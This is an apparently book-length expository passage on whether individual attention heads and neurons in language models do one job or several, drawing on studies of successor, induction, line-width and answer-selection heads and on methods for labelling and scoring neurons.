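An early survey from 2023 used both precautions. It examined head 1.4 in a small transformer with four attention layers and no neurons. In earlier work on Python docstrings, this head had acted as a rough previous-token head in one part of the prompt and as an induction head in another.

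The researchers ran the model on 5,000 samples of web text and code from its training data. This gave about 5 million rows, each showing how the head divides its attention from one position. They wrote rules for a few simple behaviours and classified a row only if a rule accounted for at least 95% of it. In the largest group of rows, the head attended to the last few tokens. In the second largest, it was inactive, meaning it attended to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The third largest group fitted no rule.

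When the current token was a line break followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows fitted no rule. Many of these unclassified rows seemed to share a pattern the researchers hadn't defined, in which the head attends to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

They then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. They made the head attend only to the start token at the position where each behaviour occurs.

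| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first | Average probability of right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, then 25% | 0.28, then 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100%, then 4% | 0.55, then 0.11 |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100%, then 80% | 0.87, then 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had little effect, so the model depends on the head for all three behaviours. The experiment doesn't show how often each behaviour matters in real text, because the researchers designed the prompts to produce these behaviours. They also didn't work out how the head's weights produce the three behaviours, so some of them may follow from a shared rule.

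### A successor head that also completes acronyms

The name "successor head" is better founded than most because it is based on a head's weights. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". The researchers took tokens from eight kinds of ordered list, including numbers, months and letters, and passed each token through a head's OV circuit. A head qualified if, for more than half of the tokens, it raised the logit of the next item more than that of any other item in the list. In Pythia 1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the runner-up.

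To see what this head does in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues randomly sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the model's training data. They removed the head's direct effect at each position and kept the cases where the loss rose. They sorted these cases into four behaviours, using the tokens that the head attended to most and the correct next token:

- **Succession:** the head attends to an item in an ordered list, and the next item is correct.
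- **Acronyms:** after "Microsoft Test Manager (", for example, the correct token is "MT".
- **Greater-than:** the head attends to "first", for example, and "third" is correct.
- **Copying:** the head attends to an earlier copy of the correct token.

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. Acronyms, greater-than and copying together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four behaviours.

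These figures depend on the type of ablation. Resampling replaces the head's output with its output on other text. An indirect effect passes through later components. The total effect includes both direct and indirect effects.

| Effect removed | Succession | Acronyms | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, by resampling | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Total, by averaging | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
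| Total, by resampling | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |
| Indirect, by averaging | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |
| Indirect, by resampling | 5.8% | 2.7% | 11% | 8% |

Succession is the largest named behaviour for the direct and total effects, but not for the indirect effect, where about 70% of the saving fits no category. The categories are also fairly loose because they are based on where the head attended and which token was correct, but not on what the head wrote, so some cases may count as succession by coincidence. Even so, the sample shows that a head can pass a strict test on its weights when much of what it does is something the test didn't cover.

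### Every head in GPT-2 small

Surveying every head in a model this way would take a lot of work. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a faster and rougher method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which ideally stands for one recognisable property of the text. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all 12 heads side by side. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore has one slice per head, and head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

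$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

For every head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the largest shares and read examples of text that activated them. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Eight more heads had only one or two exceptions, four had two clear groups of features, and the other 118 were more mixed. The researchers conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

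They regard this as a lower bound, because ten features can easily miss a head's rarer roles. But the figure also depends on how broad a description the reader accepts. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of the text, and the annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that "context head" could cover them all. The 90% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a narrow description fails, but a weaker estimate of how many heads no single description can cover.

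Kissane and colleagues checked one head, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its top features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the base64 code (a string of letters and digits that looks random) after "pic.twitter.com/". They wrote a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. This head is also one of the eight backup name movers from the IOI circuit, a label that doesn't cover its role in predicting web addresses.

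Several other heads from that circuit appear in their notes.

| Head | Label from IOI | Main theme of its top features |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Previous token | The previous token (all features) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Repeated tokens (eight of ten) |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually names, with some induction |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | The word "of" (top six) |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | Phrases that give reasons, such as "just because" |
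| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |

The features support the IOI labels for 4.11, 3.0 and 9.9 well, but they don't suggest the other three. Those three roles could still be real even though they are missing from the heads' top ten features. The autoencoders for layers 0 and 7 reproduced the model's behaviour on IOI poorly, and those for the late layers also had large errors. Kissane and colleagues suspect that late layers have features for individual names that are too rare for an autoencoder to learn.

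Other researchers have tried to split heads using their weights directly. A singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies this to head 9.6, one of the three name movers in the IOI circuit. One direction separates names from action words such as "went" and "gave", while others relate to how prominent an entity is and to the start of the sequence. The decomposition always produces orthogonal directions, so their orthogonality isn't evidence that the head has separate jobs. The example sentences also resemble IOI prompts, so they provide little evidence of how the head behaves in other text.

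In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) decomposed every head in Llama 3.2 1B and used a language model to describe the strongest directions. One head had a part that matched holiday words with seasonal words, so that "pumpkin" attended to an earlier "Halloween". Setting this part to zero weakened that attention. Another part of the same head concerned places. The descriptions of the holiday directions predicted their activity with scores of at least 0.93 out of 1, while those of the place directions scored 0.67 and 0.85. Random guessing would score 0.143. Cho and colleagues warn that high scores don't prove a direction is meaningful, because the same technique can produce plausible descriptions of random directions.

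### The line-width head

The clearest recent case is a head in an early layer of Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic researchers found it while studying how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The head attends from one line break to a previous one and, together with character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the width of the line, so "line-width head" described its task role well.

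*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) then examined the same head across the model's full range of text, using a tool that displays the passages where a head attends most strongly, and found two more behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits long words into several tokens, and in "interpretability" the head often attends from "ability" back to "interpret". The tokenizer also splits years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and in "1776" the head attends from "776" back to "1".

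Luger and colleagues have two reasons to treat words and years as separate cases, although both involve joining the pieces of something that the tokenizer has cut. First, they collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs where it wrote most, and used principal component analysis to plot them along the few directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Second, they passed a feature for years through the head's weights and looked for other features that the head treats similarly. The closest ones were all about years.

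The clusters alone would be weak evidence. Numbers and word fragments have different vectors to begin with, and Luger and colleagues note that two behaviours can look separate in such a plot even if the difference has no effect on the attention score, so they use the plots only to suggest hypotheses. The features for years are better evidence, because they show which inputs the head's own weights group together.

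The years behaviour also shows how easily a description can be wrong at the ends of its range. Luger and colleagues kept a prompt fixed, changed only the year, and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cut-off. The attention patterns and an analysis of individual examples had both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. The rule "links the two parts of a year" is wrong for only 13 of those 1,000 years, but they are recent years that modern text probably mentions often.

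Luger and colleagues are "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic, and say that the three behaviours cover most of the examples they browsed. They give no percentages, so we don't know how much of the head's activity concerns line width. A more direct test, which nobody has yet done for this head, would be to build three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output.

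They chose this head because it was unusually easy to interpret. Another head in the same model attended mostly between places and people, but in one passage it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Anyone who sorted the second head's behaviour by the visible tokens would have treated this case as noise or as another unrelated behaviour.

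### Polysemanticity with and without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic too, but the consequences are different. If a neuron responds equally to years and to split words, it adds the same vector, $w_{\text{out}}$, in both cases, so later components can distinguish the two only by using other neurons whose activity differs between them. This is an example of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping combinations of these.

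A head doesn't have this limitation, because what it writes depends on what it reads. Suppose a head's OV matrix has just two parts, so that a token with vector $x$ contributes

$$x W_{OV} = (x \cdot a_1)\, b_1 + (x \cdot a_2)\, b_2$$

before the attention weight scales it. If the "1" in "1776" matches only $a_1$, the head writes along $b_1$. If "interpret" matches only $a_2$, the head writes along $b_2$. A later component that reads along $b_1$ will then respond to the year and ignore the word, without help from any other head. Real heads have room for many more such directions, up to 64 in GPT-2 small.

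Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, while a polysemantic neuron always involves it. A head can also be polysemantic with superposition, if several heads jointly produce each behaviour. They haven't determined which applies to the line-width head. If it has no superposition, splitting the head into three would give a complete account of it. Otherwise, a full list of its behaviours would describe only its part in each one.

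In May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published in October 2026, splits a model's weights into small parts without assuming that heads are the right units, and finds that the parts in attention layers usually span several heads. One behaviour it studies this way is attending to the previous token, which researchers often attribute to a single head. But a behaviour can be spread over several heads that each make sense alone, so these findings are not necessarily an example of what Luger and colleagues described.

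### A census of 1,024 heads

The individual cases might be exceptions that researchers noticed because they were striking. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B attend in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels.

Much of a head's attention isn't informative. The weights always sum to 1, so when no token is useful to a head, its attention goes to a "sink", usually the first token of the text. Attending to the sink adds very little to the residual stream. Sinks received 60% of all attention in Mistral 7B, and 84% in layer 2. Oskin spread a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens instead. In the two layers tested, this did more damage than removing the head's output entirely, which supports the view that sinks let a head stay inactive.

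Oskin excluded attention sinks and sorted the remaining attention into twelve operations by where the attended token was. Attention to distant function words, such as articles and commas, fit none of the twelve.

| Where the attention went | Share outside sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and the eight before it | 33.4% |
| Tokens 9–64 back | 19.1% |
| Content words 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| Function words 65 or more back | 17.3% |
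| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotes | 5.8% |
| Induction targets | 3.4% |
| Earlier copies of the current token, or the token before them | 2.5% |

The median head put only 23% of its non-sink attention on the largest of its shares among the twelve operations. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. Some heads were specialists, including one in layer 18 that put about half of its non-sink attention on induction targets.

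Oskin concludes that every head runs several operations at once, but the census is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it sorts attention mostly by distance. A head that always attended to the subject of the current verb would look diffuse, since the subject can be two words back or twenty. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure local heads.

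The classification can also make a polysemantic head look simple. It would count most of the line-width head's attention within years and split words as attention to the previous token, and it would leave out the head's attention to line breaks because Oskin counts line breaks as sinks. The head would probably look like a fairly pure previous token head, and the data would not show its original function.

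The census also covers only the QK half of each head, not what the head writes, and Oskin didn't use ablation to check which operations the heads perform. Novels contain few web addresses and no Python code, so behaviours like those of heads 10.2 and 1.4 would hardly appear. The census is good evidence that few heads in Mistral 7B spend most of their attention on one simple positional pattern, but it can't establish how many heads do unrelated things.

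Kadem and Zheng suggest that polysemanticity increases with model size. The surveys can't settle this, because each used a different model, sample of text and standard for calling two behaviours unrelated.

### How much of a head one label covers

To test the reverse, Gould and colleagues collected 64 prompts from real text in which the model had to continue a numbered list. On all 64, the successor head, 12.0, directly raised the right answer's logit more than any other head did. Head 12.0 is therefore likely to matter when the model continues a numbered list. But succession accounts for only 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss, so a reduction in loss from this head doesn't reliably indicate that the text contains a list.

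The labels "line-width head" and "backup name mover" can also accurately describe a head's role in a task while covering a small part of what the head does.

Disabling head 12.0 to stop Pythia 1.4B from continuing lists would probably also make the model worse at acronyms, and a test on lists alone wouldn't reveal the damage. But a list of separate behaviours isn't always the best replacement for a narrow label. Luger and colleagues suspect that one head, first studied on multiple-choice questions, does a single, more general job in all the varied text where it is active.

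## Varied behaviour that may be one general operation

A neuron can seem to do many things when a researcher has misdescribed the one thing it does. Olah once illustrated this common mistake with an imaginary neuron that detects U-shaped, floppy ears. A researcher takes it for a golden retriever detector, then finds that it also responds to several other kinds of dog, all of which have such ears.

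The description "floppy ears" is also more informative than a list of breeds, because it implies that the neuron will respond to a floppy-eared breed nobody has tested and won't respond to a golden retriever whose ears are out of the picture.

When a named head behaves unexpectedly, the correction can be either to list its separate behaviours or to give it a more general label. The line-width head seems to require a list of three behaviours, whereas "copy suppression" is a general label that replaced a narrower one. Researchers have disagreed about which correction is right for induction heads.

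### Two definitions of an induction head

Under the literal rule, an induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues traced how a head does this, with help from a previous token head, in a two-layer model without neurons.

Tracing the mechanism is much harder in larger models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came next last time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). For a random sequence of $n$ tokens shown twice, the simplest prefix-matching score is

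$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1. Random tokens suit this purpose because a head can't score well just by attending to words that would plausibly come next.

Some researchers measure only the attention half. For example, *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses prefix matching as a proxy for both properties. This can lose information. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a prefix-matching score was worse than a score for the whole head at finding the training examples that promote induction.

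A high score on both halves still doesn't show that a head uses the two-head mechanism, or that induction is its main function. Variengien, in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, points out that random tokens remove almost everything that makes natural text predictable except repetition. A head that does something more complex in ordinary text may perform induction when repetition is the only useful pattern. For instance, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads on both scores, so they are also induction heads by the behavioural definition. The score also misses some heads that depend heavily on distant context.

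Even the literal rule doesn't specify which token to copy if "cat" followed "the" once and "dog" followed it later. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B attend to the latest successor, some to the earliest, and some also use what came before "the".

### What the literal rule leaves out

In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the literal rule on a two-layer model without neurons. They chose tokens after which induction is especially useful. Wherever the rule implied that some information didn't matter to the induction heads, they replaced it with information from an unrelated text. If the rule is right, this should not make the model's predictions worse.

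Each description's score is the share of the heads' benefit that survived. A score of 0% means the model predicts no better than when its induction heads read only unrelated text, and 100% means it predicts as well as the original model.

| Information the heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the literal rule needs | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
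| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the full output of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The literal rule recovered only 35%, even on tokens that favour induction. It was nearly right about what the heads copy (the values), but not about what they match against earlier tokens (the queries). Adding the last three tokens helped, which suggests that the heads attend more to longer matches.

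Olah gave the golden retriever example in reply to this result, arguing that the experiment had refined the description of these heads without showing that they do unrelated things. The original researchers had already allowed for longer matches and regarded induction heads as one kind of copying head. The person who had cited the result then agreed that it probably didn't bear on whether the heads have other jobs.

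That seems right, because the experiment measured what information the heads use on tokens chosen for induction. It can't rule out that they have other functions on other tokens. Olah accepts that induction heads may be slightly polysemantic, with one dominant function. Variengien doesn't know whether the literal rule is mostly true or covers only a small part of what the heads do.

### Matching on rhyme, language and meaning

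Olsson and colleagues also examined what high-scoring heads do in meaningful text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that follows translations. As the model reads a sentence that appeared earlier in another language, the head attends to the earlier words whose translations should come next, even when the word order differs.

Another head matched abstract patterns. Each line of the prompt contained words from categories such as months and animals, followed by a number that stood for the pattern. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with it. On similar prompts, the head put about 65% of its attention on the right places.

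| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The literal copying head has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three, so the score can't separate literal heads from abstract ones. Olsson and colleagues suggest that all three heads may follow a single rule, which is to find an earlier place similar to the present one and predict something similar to what came next. Literal copying would then be a special case, just as copying English text amounts to translating it with English as the target language. They also suggest that a head may copy literally when it reads tokens directly and behave more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers.

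A rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 provides more detailed evidence. Luger and colleagues found that it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. To find out why, they used QK attribution, which Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had applied to the same model. If the residual stream at the reading position is roughly a sum of feature vectors $u_a$, and at the attended position a sum of vectors $v_b$, then

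$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} \approx \sum_{a,b} u_a W_{QK}\, v_b^{\top}.$$

Each pair of features therefore contributes its own term to the attention score. In literal induction, the largest term would pair "the current token is X" with "the token after X". In the rhyming head, the match was looser, and the largest term paired an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV half copied as in literal induction, reading a line break and raising the logit of a line break.

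Luger and colleagues found other heads that match a word with its translation or antonym, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. An induction score that counts only identical tokens misses this behaviour.

Literal and looser matches can also both add to the same attention score. Given "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" matched the feature for "token after Mary", while features for the names of aunts and uncles separately matched each other. Both pairs raised the score. The literal rule describes one term of this sum, so it isn't surprising that such heads behave sensibly when that term is missing.

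The claim that only the matching varies is less certain for translation. A head that copied the French word exactly would predict the wrong token in an English sentence, so the head or a later layer has to turn it into English. The translation head's copying score is only 0.20, and it didn't always raise the right word's logit even when it attended to the right place. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the head's output further.

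Matching and copying also matter on tasks that give the model a few solved examples. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, blocked only the induction attention pattern of certain heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. Performance fell about as much as when they removed the heads entirely, or more. This is good evidence that the heads help by performing induction, but it doesn't show that induction is the main mechanism for such tasks. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that removing the heads that write function vectors hurt performance more than removing induction heads.

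### Token and concept induction

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that they could largely remove literal and fuzzy copying separately, which suggests that the two are not always the same operation in the same heads.

Some research distinguishes token induction heads from concept induction heads. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window", the next token. A concept head attends to "ane", the word's last token, because models tend to collect information about the whole word there.

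To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues gave the model a repeated passage ending in a word of several tokens. In a second version, they replaced the first copy of the passage with random tokens, so there was nothing to copy from. Then they patched one head's output from the intact version into the altered one, at the position just before the word, and measured how much the probability of the word's second token rose. A head that carried only the next token shouldn't affect that probability. To find token heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

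In Llama 2 7B, ablating the top concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but didn't impair the model's ability to copy nonsense. Ablating the top token heads did the reverse. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because either group of heads can do this without the other.

After the researchers ablated 32 token heads, the model began to paraphrase text it should have repeated exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". After the same treatment, Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form.

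The concept heads' output also wasn't tied to one language. When Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama 2 7B tended to produce the word from the Spanish prompt, translated into Chinese.

In each of four models, token and concept scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated across all heads, but a few heads copied both tokens and concepts. Head 11.2 is the third strongest token head in Llama 2 7B, yet it also attends to "ane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a concept. In OLMo 2 7B, some of the top concept heads scored high on token copying earlier in training. The effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

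Both groups find a match and copy what comes next, and that may be the best description of head 11.2. But this description doesn't distinguish the group needed for translation from the group needed for copying nonsense, so the two narrower labels are more useful for predicting the effect of an ablation.

### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A small group of heads attended to the right option and copied its letter. The heads' QK circuits paired a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question with a key feature for "correct answer". When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answer changed. They warned that their names for the heads described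 roles on this prompt, and they expected the heads to do other things on other prompts.

Luger and colleagues then looked at one of these heads, the answer-selection head, across the full distribution. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. They included a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. A plot of the head's query, key and output vectors showed one continuous cloud, whereas the line-width head's vectors had formed separate clusters.

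In every example that Luger and colleagues analysed, the OV circuit copied the content stored at the attended token, much as in induction. The QK circuit always paired a key feature that seemed to mark some content as relevant with a query feature for being about to produce that content, but the specific features varied with the kind of text. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurred with the key feature for sentiment. The head could be performing one operation or many separate ones that happen to follow the same template.

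To investigate, Luger and colleagues compared features through the head's "virtual weights", which show how features interact after they pass through the head's matrices. Let $W_K$ be the part of $W_{QK}$ that turns a token's vector into a key, let $f$ be the "correct answer" feature, and let $g$ be any other feature. The comparison is

$$\cos(fW_K,\; gW_K),$$

which is 1 if the head's key weights send both features in the same direction and 0 if they send them at right angles. For example, $f = (1, 1)$ and $g = (1, -1)$ are at right angles. If $W_K$ keeps only the first number, both become 1, and the head can't tell them apart when it decides where to attend.

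The features closest to "correct answer" by this measure were other features that marked content as relevant, and they were not specific to multiple-choice questions. Before the projection, they had been nearly at right angles to "correct answer". The query side showed the same pattern. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

This is better evidence for a single operation than a similarity between examples, because it comes from the head's own weights. But a head's key space has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and the feature dictionary for this model has ten million entries, so some unrelated features will be close together by chance. The evidence therefore depends on whether the closest features share a theme, and a reader might find a theme as loose as "relevant content" in many lists.

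Luger and colleagues' "best guess" is that a single function explains the varied behaviour, but they say they aren't fully convinced. They had examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to check against the rest of the data.

Experiments on Llama 3 models give another reason to doubt that "correct answer" accurately describes what such heads attend to. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* compares prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after them. When the question comes last, the model can't mark an option as correct while processing it, because it hasn't yet processed the question. Yet nearly the same heads made the largest direct contributions to the answer in both formats. The heads could use different features in the two formats, and Claude Haiku 3.5 may work differently, but the result makes a narrow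 label less plausible.

### The same-set suppression head

Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends mostly between places and people. They found a precise rule for it that worked very well on prompts they wrote themselves but only partly fitted ordinary text.

In one text, the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known as a Nets player. This suggested that the head avoids attending between things that belong together. In sentences written to test the idea, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played there, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

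The researchers then generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and stated that all were in the same country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. Picking a city at random would give 20%.

The head's weights explain the preference. Luger and colleagues computed a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, then subtracted each set's average from its vectors.

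| Vectors compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| A country's query and foreign cities' keys | +0.01 |

A country and its cities start out with similar representations, and the head's weights reverse this relation. The head reduces attention to the country's own cities, which leaves the foreign city with the highest score. The name "same-set suppression" fits because the head doesn't select for foreign cities in particular.

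In natural text, some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places. In others, it attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. For many examples, Luger and colleagues couldn't easily tell whether the rule applied. They think they have isolated one part of what the head does with places, though it isn't cleanly separable from the rest.

One puzzling case, the attention from "Ivory Coast" to a word that carried information about Zambia, turned out to fit the rule. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with each of the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, compared with 0.87 for Ivory Coast and 0.08 for Zambia. Attention was usually higher from countries other than Zambia, as the rule predicts, but the rule doesn't explain why it was so much higher from Ivory Coast than from most others.

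### Labels too broad to be wrong

A researcher can always deal with exceptions by making the label broader. "Suppresses members of the same set" could become "relates places to each other" and then "relates things to each other". Each version fits more examples than the last, but the final one fits almost every attention head.

The Redwood experiment shows the same trade-off in numbers. One description recovered 91%, partly because it let four first-layer heads run exactly as in the original model and so included no claim about what they contribute. A description with no claims at all would recover 100%. The researchers weren't satisfied with how little the 91% version specified, so they tried one in which three of the four heads act as if they read only the current token. It recovered 86%, but it is more informative because the experiment could have shown the extra claim to be false.

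Similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions* gives induction heads as an example. Heads that all score highly on random tokens may follow different rules on other inputs, so the score is a poor guide to the effect of removing one.

Of these labels, "copies relevant content" is the most at risk of being unfalsifiable. If "relevant" just means whatever the head attends to, no example can count against the label. Testing it requires a definition of relevant content that doesn't depend on the head's attention, for example a list of features that mark it. The label must also rule something out, such as strong attention to tokens with none of those features. Transformers have many copying heads, so the label has to distinguish this one mainly by specifying which content it copies.

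A general label should also predict cases that its author hasn't seen. "Matches words by some relation" covers rhymes, translations and antonyms, but it doesn't predict which of them a particular head will match. "Matches line endings by sound" predicts that the head will match rhymes, so a rhyming poem where it doesn't match them would count against that label.

Luger and colleagues note that they could test a written description of the answer-selection head on every example in the data, or have another model do so. They have found exceptions to same-set suppression but none to the broad account of answer selection. It isn't yet clear what would count as an exception to the broad account, so the lack of exceptions doesn't make it better supported.

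## Functional names for neurons

Written descriptions of neurons are easier to test than those of attention heads, because a neuron's activation is a single number, whereas a head can write a different vector for each passage. Researchers can predict a neuron's activation from its description and check the prediction on as much text as they like. They have therefore labelled hundreds of thousands of neurons and developed standard ways to score the labels.

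### Triggers and effects

The usual way to label a neuron is to run the model on a collection of texts, find the passages where the neuron is most active, and describe what they have in common. People used to do this by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

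*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that most neuron descriptions are about what triggers the neuron. They describe the activation $n$, which is only one factor in the neuron's output $n\,w_{\text{out}}$. A label for the other factor would describe how adding $w_{\text{out}}$ changes the model's predictions. The two descriptions can differ a lot. For example, a neuron that responds to days of the week might raise the logits of "morning" and "evening". Calling it a "weekday neuron" would leave out this effect, just as naming a head after its attention plot leaves out what the head writes.

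### One neuron on three datasets

The passages at the top of the list depend on which texts the researcher used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. They used "neuron" to mean each of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for the marker that opens each sentence, not a feed-forward neuron like those discussed so far. Researchers often use this vector as a summary of the sentence.

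The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of a song. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006", and the sentences from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, the novels and two different samples of Wikipedia. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were a neuron's top ten, the top ten for a random direction in the same 768-dimensional space, or ten random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions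 and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

The patterns were mostly real, but neurons had an average of 2.5 different ones across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern isn't even good evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the layout of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours and share a topic, whatever the direction represents. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different cluster of sentences lies furthest along the same direction in each one. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the ten highest activations didn't overlap, so none of the top sentences from the dataset with lower activations would have made the top ten in the other. Some of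 the patterns probably also came from annotators being too eager to find them, since one annotator found almost three times as many per set as another.

A few meanings held across datasets. In each dataset, for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs followed such a pattern in all four datasets, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

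The study is now mainly of historical interest as a description of BERT, and it covered earlier layers only informally. But the risk applies to any label based on narrow data. Olah's explanations of arithmetic failed on the full training distribution in much the same way.

### False alarms and misses

Top examples can mislead even when they come from varied text, because they leave out inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for such inputs for 300 neurons whose descriptions were among GPT-4's best, scoring at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had another model write sentences containing words that fit the description, and they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron.

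The neurons responded to 64% of the inputs that matched their descriptions (precision). The descriptions covered only 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons (recall). The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 out of 1. One neuron, supposedly for "days of the week", responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

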